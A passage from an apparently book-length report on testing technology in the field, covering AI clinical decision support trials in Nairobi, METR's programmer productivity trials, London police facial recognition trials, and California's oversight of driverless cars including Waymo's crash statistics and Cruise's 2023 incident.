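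From March, Penda also coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues in acting on red warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% in the AI group, and stayed near 40% in the group without AI. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The later 13% reduction therefore reflects both an improved tool and the effort to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might see a reduction closer to 4%.

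Such changes are reasonable in a new product, and a trial that forbade them would have left clinicians with a slow tool. The usual solution is to treat the early weeks as a pilot and then freeze the product, or at least to record each version and analyse its results separately. The company should choose the pilot's end date before it sees the results, because otherwise it could exclude a bad month by calling it part of the pilot.

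In the comparison group, AI Consult ran silently during visits and logged the warnings it would have shown. For a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, it logged several red warnings that nobody could see, and the patient died. An infant in the AI group died after the tool had recommended oxygen, during a period when red warnings did not appear reliably on the screen. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. Running a tool silently protects patients if its advice is bad, but it also keeps useful warnings from clinicians. Anyone planning a shadowing study should decide beforehand whether somebody will read the most urgent warnings in time to act.

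### A second trial, of patients' health

A separate team then tested AI Consult with patients' health as the main outcome. PATH (2025), a global health nonprofit, announced this trial in March, while the first study was still running. The Gates Foundation paid for the new trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

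*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinicians in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A case counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm or a safety lapse such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

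Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the comparison group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment made sense because the groups were very uneven in size within clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 24 and 329. Still, the evidence of a benefit is weak because the estimate changed direction with the adjustment.

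The trial was also too small to detect a modest one. Its planners had aimed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Suppose that the tool really lowers the rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. The sample-size formula used earlier for the hiring tool, multiplied by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, gives a total of

2 × 1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004² ≈ 52,000 patients.

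That is more than five times the number enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely and a small one possible.

Their expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the AI group, much as in the first study. Better decisions may take longer than 14 days to affect a patient's health. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinician, with AI Consult's help, referred an infant with a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. If the infant had gone home and stayed stable for two weeks, the trial might have counted the visit as a success. This is a single case, so it does not show how often a short follow-up misses such problems.

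### Spillover and stopping

Clinicians in the same clinic share advice. One who answered the first study's survey said that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Researchers call this spillover, and it makes a tool look less useful than it is. If the tool prevents errors in 8 visits out of 100, and colleagues without it get a quarter of that benefit, the trial will show a difference of only 6 visits per 100.

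In the second trial, the effects of AI Consult could have spilled over into the comparison group in several ways. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in that group access to the tool, and 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in mostly the same clinics. Clinicians in the first study had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared, and anyone who used the tool in March and worked without it in May could have kept those habits.

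Assigning whole clinics would have reduced the problem, but each group would have had only eight of the 16 clinics, and one unusually good clinic could have swayed the result. Randomising clinicians was probably the better choice.

A trial also needs rules about when to stop. An independent safety board reviewed the second trial after its first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it if patients seemed to be at risk. The researchers set no rule that allowed them to stop early for good results, so they had to continue even if early results were promising. If researchers test for an effect at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data and stop at the first positive result, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of appearing to work.

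Extending a trial because its result was nearly positive creates the same risk. The team did consider an extension to study deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it after simulations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which 16 programmers each worked both with and without AI. They had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly chose, with equal odds, whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

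Listing the tasks first was important because AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into more pieces. A count of lines or finished pieces may then rise even though no more work gets done. Here the task stayed the same, and the researchers compared how long it took.

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Users' opinions were also favorable in Kenya, where every clinician who answered the survey about AI Consult said it improved care. The programmers' mistake is a good reason not to treat users' opinions as a measure of what a tool does.

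A slowdown among these programmers does not mean that AI slows programmers elsewhere. They knew their projects extremely well, and those projects were large and had strict standards. They also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same prepared task, and those with AI finished it about 21% faster, though with wide uncertainty. Both results may be right for their own conditions, so a company would learn more from the trial whose tasks and staff were more like its own.

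### When people refuse to work without the tool

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original group took part, and they now finished tasks 18% faster with AI. The new recruits were 4% faster. The confidence intervals for both estimates included zero. METR (2026) also warned that the figures were unreliable, because the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI.

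Some developers refused to join, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. The coin flip was still fair, but it applied only to tasks that developers were willing to risk having to do without AI.

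Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average saving of 30%. If she withholds three of the four high-saving tasks from the trial, the average for the remaining seven is about 17%, and no analysis of those seven can recover the true figure. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large one.

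Agents also made it harder to measure time, because some programmers left an agent to work on one task while they did another, and could not say how long the first had taken. METR is considering running shorter trials with better pay, using fixed tasks, or assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI. Fixed tasks would prevent people from withholding work, but would bring back the artificial setting that the first trial had avoided.

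The first trial measured the 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025, and coding tools have changed greatly since. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025. AI Consult's results likewise come from GPT-4o, a model from the same period. A field trial can take so long that the product is out of date when the results appear, which is a good reason to repeat trials rather than skip them.

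### Who had to act

Nobody outside the hospitals and Epic had a clear duty to respond to the Michigan findings. The sepsis tool had not needed review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, and there was no central system for reporting failures, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Epic released a replacement model, but customers had to switch to it themselves. Michigan's hospital kept using alerts from the first version until November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their criticism. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

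Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The safety board and the ethics committee could intervene in the trial, but the choice to use the tool in ordinary care was largely Penda's. Penda had a fair case for keeping it, because it cost about four US cents per patient, improved clinicians' decisions and showed no sign of causing harm, but this evidence would not justify telling patients that the tool makes them recover faster.

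METR's trials did not oblige anyone to act on the results. METR responded to the second by publishing its flaws and starting to redesign the study. An employer could go further and run a similar trial among its own programmers, with an agreement to cancel the subscription if the tool saved no time. It would have to run the trial before the programmers came to depend on the tool, or it would face the same refusals.

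## Police trials of live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, tested live facial recognition on crowds in ten deployments between August 2016 and February 2019. Unlike the clinical trials in Nairobi, these had no comparison group, and officers could stop or arrest people who had never agreed to take part. The trials contributed to a long dispute over how often the software was wrong, in which the two sides calculated the error rate by dividing by different totals.

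### From a camera to a stop

Before a deployment, police compile a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. Cameras film passers-by, and software converts each face into a digital signature and scores its similarity to every image on the watchlist. If a score reaches a threshold that the police have set, the software sends an alert showing the two images. An officer judges whether the match is credible, and colleagues on the street may then stop the person and check their identity.

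Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measures accuracy with two rates. The true positive identification rate is how often the system correctly identifies someone on the watchlist when they pass the camera. The false positive identification rate is how often it produces an alert when someone who is not on the watchlist passes. Raising the similarity score required for an alert lowers both rates. A longer watchlist raises the false positive rate, because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it.

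### Eight correct matches out of 42

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six deployments, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. They sat with officers in the control rooms and attended briefings. The software raised 46 alerts, and they analysed 42, leaving out three that came before the street teams were ready and one repeat match of the same person.

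| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed | 4 |
| An identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| An identity check showed that the match was right | 8 |

The best-known result is that 8 of 42 matches, or 19%, were confirmed as correct. ABC News reported this under the headline *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent* (Davies, 2019), but the study does not establish that, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people. If the four who got away were all correct matches, the figure would be 12 of 42, or 29%. If all 20 were correct, which is unlikely, it would be 67%.

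The figure for stops is more certain. Officers completed 22 identity checks, and 14 of them (64%) were on the wrong person. Officers had judged all 14 of these matches credible, so human review was a weak safeguard. They rejected no alerts until about midway through the third observed deployment.

The system could also match someone correctly to a watchlist entry that was out of date. Staff compiled the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some people triggered alerts for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have put them on the list.

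Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met attacked the findings when they were published. The force had earlier seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply.

### Dividing by alerts or by faces

The Met counts false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned by the cameras. By that measure, the software used in the trial period had a false positive rate of about 0.1%, averaged over four deployments. The totals explain how this rate is consistent with "four out of five wrong".

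Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces, and the software raised seven false alerts and one genuine one.

false alerts / all alerts = 7 / 8 = 87.5%

false alerts / faces scanned = 7 / 8,600 ≈ 0.08%

Both figures are based on the same seven mistakes. The first measures how far an officer can trust an alert, and the second how likely the cameras are to mistakenly pick out a passer-by.

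The figures differ so much because wanted people are rare in a crowd. The formula used for the share of approved borrowers who repay also gives the share of alerts that are correct, if wanted people replace borrowers who repay and alerts replace approvals.

According to the Met's later figures, the software recognises 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 0.017% of everyone else. At those rates, 84% of alerts would be correct if one passer-by in 1,000 were on the watchlist. With the same software, only 34% would be correct if one in 10,000 were.

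Either figure can mislead on its own. If the crowd doubles, the number of people wrongly flagged also doubles, but the rate per face stays the same. On a day when nobody on the watchlist walks past, a single false alert makes 100% of alerts wrong. If a force published the number of faces, alerts, stops and confirmed matches for each deployment, readers could work out both figures.

Neither figure includes the wanted people the software missed. Nobody knows how many wanted people are in a real crowd, so the Met put some of its own officers and technical staff on a second watchlist and had them walk past the cameras.

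### Volunteers in a live crowd

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, applied the same idea on a larger scale for the Met and South Wales Police, with funding from the Home Office, the interior ministry. It recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, with police cadets to cover the under-18s. In July and August 2022 they walked through the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff, and staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass.

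The volunteers were not on the police watchlists, so a correct match could not interrupt the operation. The laboratory later replayed the video against its own watchlist, which held the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 police custody images. This list was roughly 18 times the size of a large operational one, which gave the software many more opportunities to make mistakes, and Mansfield then scaled the false positive rate down to a list of 10,000.

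The table gives the results for about 4,000 passes. The last column applies the scaled rate to a crowd of 30,000, about a day's crowd in central London.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False positive rate, 178,000 images | Estimated rate, 10,000 images | False alerts per 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | below 0.004% | about 1 at most |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | about 1 at most |
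| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 4 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 8 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 20 |

The laboratory also ran the London video with looser settings for detecting faces. At a threshold of 0.60, this raised the recognition rate to 89% and the estimated false positive rate to 0.017%, or one in 6,000. These became the headline figures, much better than the earlier software's 72% and one in 1,000.

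The one-in-6,000 figure is based on 12 false alerts, all caused by seven people. Each volunteer walked past about ten times, and someone who resembles a stranger on the watchlist will probably do so on every pass. The 4,000 passes are therefore weaker evidence about rare errors than one pass each by 4,000 different people would be.

The 89% may also be too high. The laboratory took high-quality watchlist photographs of the volunteers around the time of the deployments, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Volunteers were also told not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. No officers reviewed the alerts, so the test could not show whether human review had improved since Romford.

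### Differences between groups

At lower thresholds, the software falsely matched a disproportionate number of Black people. At a threshold of 0.56, it falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White. Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes, and the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance.

At a threshold of 0.60, with the looser settings, the system falsely matched seven volunteers, four Asian and three Black. Mansfield reports no statistically significant imbalance at that threshold and calls the system equitable there. But White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If everyone had been equally at risk, the chance of finding no White person among the seven would be about 0.55^7, or 1.5%. This rough check was made after seeing the result, so it does not prove bias, but it is a good reason to run a larger test before treating 0.60 as safe.

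The software also missed some groups more often than others. It recognised Black women on 83% of their passes and everyone else on 90%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051, against the laboratory's threshold of 0.05). It did worse with people under 21, partly because most of them came on the busiest day. That day it recognised 77% of shorter volunteers and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter ones.

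One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. A small test is less likely than a large one to find a significant difference, so a system can meet this criterion because the test was too small. The laboratory could instead have set the largest difference it would accept and checked whether the results ruled out a larger one.

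The police summary of the test, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports that "there are settings" at which the groups show no statistically significant difference. A member of the public would also need to know which settings the police use.

### Who chooses the threshold

If 20 wanted people were in a crowd of 30,000, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find about two more of them and add about 15 false alerts, according to the laboratory's figures. Black people would probably receive a disproportionate share of those alerts, though the size of that share would depend on the crowd and the watchlist. A test can estimate these effects, but somebody has to decide whether finding two more wanted people justifies the additional false alerts.

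The number of false alerts a force accepts may reasonably vary with whom it is looking for. A force looking for a man who had threatened to bomb a station might accept 20 false alerts, while one looking for people who had missed court dates should probably not. Accountability depends on someone with authority making the choice, recording the reason and being open to questioning about it later.

Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above "where operationally possible", which left the decision with the police. The Met had used 0.55 in all six deployments that Fussey and Murray observed. Those deployments used an earlier version of the software, so the scores may not be directly comparable. Mansfield later told MPs he believed the police did not use the low thresholds at which bias appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A published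 record of the threshold used at each deployment would be better evidence than his belief.

### A trial or a police operation

The Met called the deployments trials, but they were also live police operations. On the first day in Romford, 31 January 2019, police made eight arrests connected with the deployment, and only two resulted from alerts by the van's cameras. Police also arrested four people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras. One was wanted for a serious offence, and officers arrested the other three for drug offences. The last two people arrested were suspected shoplifters from a nearby shopping centre.

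Officers also fined a man £90 for a public order offence after he avoided the cameras and an argument followed. The trial ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests.

People can ordinarily refuse to take part in medical research by walking away, but in these trials officers could treat that as suspicious. The officers' briefing at Stratford stated that turning back was not suspicious in itself, but also described it as evidence that the cameras were disrupting crime. By the Romford trial, officers had wide discretion to stop people who avoided the cameras.

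People also had little chance to refuse to be scanned. On the first morning in Soho, pedestrians reached the information signs only after they had passed the cameras. At Stratford, avoiding the cameras meant an 18-minute detour or paying to go through an Underground station. The Met handed out leaflets and announced deployments in advance, and officers often explained the technology patiently. But the Met published no detailed information online until July 2018, after five of the ten deployments. The EU's later rules forbid police tests without consent from having negative effects on the people tested, but the London trials had no such ban.

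The trials' aims were equally unclear. The Met had a method for measuring technical accuracy, but Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for judging whether the technology was useful to the police. Officers justified the Soho deployment by citing violence concentrated at weekends between 11 pm and 4 am, but ran it during the day on a Monday and Tuesday. They had practical reasons, including staffing and a wish to test the cameras in daylight. Still, a daytime trial could not show whether the cameras helped against crime at night.

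An official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office* records ten correct identifications, eight arrests and £240,000 spent on software and equipment. The Met had no record of staff costs. It is impossible to say whether this was a success, because nobody had agreed how many arrests would justify the expense or how many wrongful stops would end the trials.

London's policing ethics panel suggested that the Met could have measured accuracy in simulated conditions with people who had consented. Germany used volunteers for a trial in Berlin, and the Met ran one volunteer-only trial in April 2019, after the ten deployments. The Met's evaluators told Fussey and Murray that this trial taught them little about real policing. A trial with volunteers cannot show how officers treat a suspect, but the police could have used one to establish accuracy first and then decided whether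 a trial with arrests was justified.

### What the courts asked for

Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. No court ruled on them, but in 2020, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules left officers too much discretion over whom they could put on a watchlist and where they could use live facial recognition, so police needed clear criteria for both.

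The court also held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. A public body has its own legal duty to consider equality, and the force could not meet that duty by relying on a supplier that kept its training data secret. The judgment made checking for bias part of a force's legal responsibilities, but it did not ban the technology or set a maximum error rate. Both forces could use evidence from the laboratory's test to meet those responsibilities.

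The Met adopted a new policy in September 2024. It allows deployments at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. It also requires senior approval and an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate.

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged that policy. In February 2024 the software had matched Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The laboratory's volunteers had included one pair of non-identical twins, whom the software did not confuse, but one pair is too few to estimate how often it mistakes a person for a relative.

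The High Court rejected the challenge on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy set clear enough limits on whom police could look for, where and why, and so avoided the faults found in the Bridges case. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on the technology's merits and refused to admit expert reports about its reach and effectiveness.

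The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling therefore gives the Met a good defence against the claim that its officers can use the cameras wherever they like, but it doesn't settle how many false alerts are acceptable or whether 0.60 is the right threshold. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was expected.

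### More cameras, and a law still to come

The Met began using live facial recognition operationally in 2020. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it ran a further pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures instead of vans. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

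The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The announcement also doesn't give the number of false alerts. At the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, there would have been about 80 false alerts.

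A correct match does not always lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. An accuracy rate would count the other 79 stops as successes if the matches were right. It would not show whether police should stop people who have broken no conditions, and the trials of 2016 to 2019 did not examine that question.

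On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a dedicated law on police facial recognition. Police would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and independent testers would have to check it for bias. A new watchdog could, in extreme cases, go to court to stop a force from using it. The watchdog would give the public a forum in Bovens's sense, with powers that neither the laboratory nor Fussey and Murray had.

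Until then, the response to a bad test depends largely on the government and the police. According to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate after the laboratory found bias in a different system, which police use to search for faces in existing images. In the meantime, police chiefs relied on training and existing procedures to protect the public. The Home Office has since tested a replacement, which forces can introduce from 2027.

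The proposals do not yet set a minimum standard for facial recognition to meet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. On 25 November, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver the expected benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The government had already paid to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales.

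## Driverless cars on public roads in California

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs the state's permission at each stage, must report its crashes, and can lose its permits. London's police, by contrast, tested facial recognition on the public under a policy they had largely written themselves. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in California with nobody at the wheel. Its former rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in 2023.

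### Permission in stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test driverless cars and later deploy them. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test first with a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over, and then without one before it can apply for a deployment permit. Cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks 500,000.

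Members of the public can ride in a test car, but under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* the company may not charge them. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Under programmes the commission set up in 2018 and 2020, companies offer free rides on a pilot permit and can charge fares once they have a deployment permit. The DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

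California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for deployment to submit its recent records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars. The company also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must define the conditions its cars can handle, such as types of road and weather. To add freeways or a new city later, it must update the safety case, drive at least 25,000 test miles and wait for approval.

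The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a company to satisfy the department, through testing, that its system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules set no maximum crash rate, so the department must judge which risks are unreasonable.

### Reports to two governments

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California requires the same reports, in full, for crashes in the state. If the federal government withdraws the order, companies in California must keep reporting under its June 2025 version. The DMV can also demand sensor data and video from the 30 seconds before a collision.

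Companies with a deployment permit report their driverless miles every quarter, along with any occasions when a car became stranded. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV can use it as a reason to demand records.

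A count of crashes means little without the mileage reports, because a company with 50 crashes could be very safe or very dangerous depending on how far its cars drove. The federal order does not require companies to report miles, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### How many miles are enough

In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. If nobody dies during the test, the rule of three gives the answer:

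n ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during that driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Injury rates can be judged much sooner because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The same fleet could cover the necessary 3.9 million miles in two months. But cars that drive that far will probably injure someone, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more realistic tests.

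| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

California's 50,000-mile requirement is far smaller. At the injury rate above, an average human driver would have about a 96% chance of driving that far without a reported injury. Testing over that distance can reveal frequent mistakes, but the DMV must rely on the safety case for evidence about rarer ones.

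Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose team reworked the problem, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build a driverless car without other precautions, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. This approach is more realistic, but the contributor grants that strong claims remain hard to prove. The final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence, which an outsider would find hardest to check.

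### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was reported hurt, including people outside the Waymo car, and regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
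|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Allowing for chance, the 82% reduction could be anywhere from about 79% to 85%, so any serious doubt has to be about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or roughly three crashes instead of an expected 58.

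The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. That figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

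### Building the human benchmark

Waymo had to construct its comparison group because nobody assigned trips at random to its cars or to human drivers. It starts with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and official estimates of how far people drive there, leaving out freeways. It then makes three choices that affect the result.

The first is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows how often each of its cars crashes, so the fair comparison is with the rate for each human driver.

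Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because people do not report every crash to the police. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city, but no plausible figure would remove the advantage.

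Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so a simple city average would make a taxi service that operates downtown look worse than it is. San Francisco has a very high benchmark and accounts for more than half of the crashes that Waymo expected from human drivers. Without that city, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

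Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. It publishes the data, so critics can redo the calculations. That was impossible for most tests in Singapore's assurance sandbox.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to the company's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

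The second figure varied widely between cities: 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco's 35% is far below Waymo's 90%, but it includes crashes that only damaged property. A company has strong reasons to report even minor damage, while a private driver may prefer not to.

To make the comparison in *Rise of the machines*, researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then read the remaining reports and judged whether an ordinary person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. The study calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies had not disclosed how many miles they had driven. California's new quarterly reports should help, but they cover only one state.

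### What the average leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because, the company says, it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. The 82% figure is therefore good evidence about the streets where Waymo already operates, but weaker evidence about freeways or snowy cities.

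Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which its car was not touched, such as when the car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide. The company excludes them because police records would not list an untouched vehicle either. This makes its count consistent with the one for human drivers, but if driverless cars cause such crashes more often than people do, the comparison will not show the difference.

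The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools the miles from every version, arguing that smaller groups would give less certain results and that recent miles already make up most of the total. Both points are true, but pooling can hide a bad update. If a new version drove the last 10 million miles and had injury crashes at twice the usual rate, it would add about seven crashes to the 182. The overall reduction would fall from 82.2% to 81.5%, a change few readers would notice.

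Waymo replies that it does not use the average to decide whether a release is safe. It tests each new version against its own acceptance criteria before release, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the company sets the most important pass mark itself.

### Cruise's incomplete account

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

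Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The department learned of it from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but poor internet connections had probably disrupted some showings. Staff who knew about the dragging had decided to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

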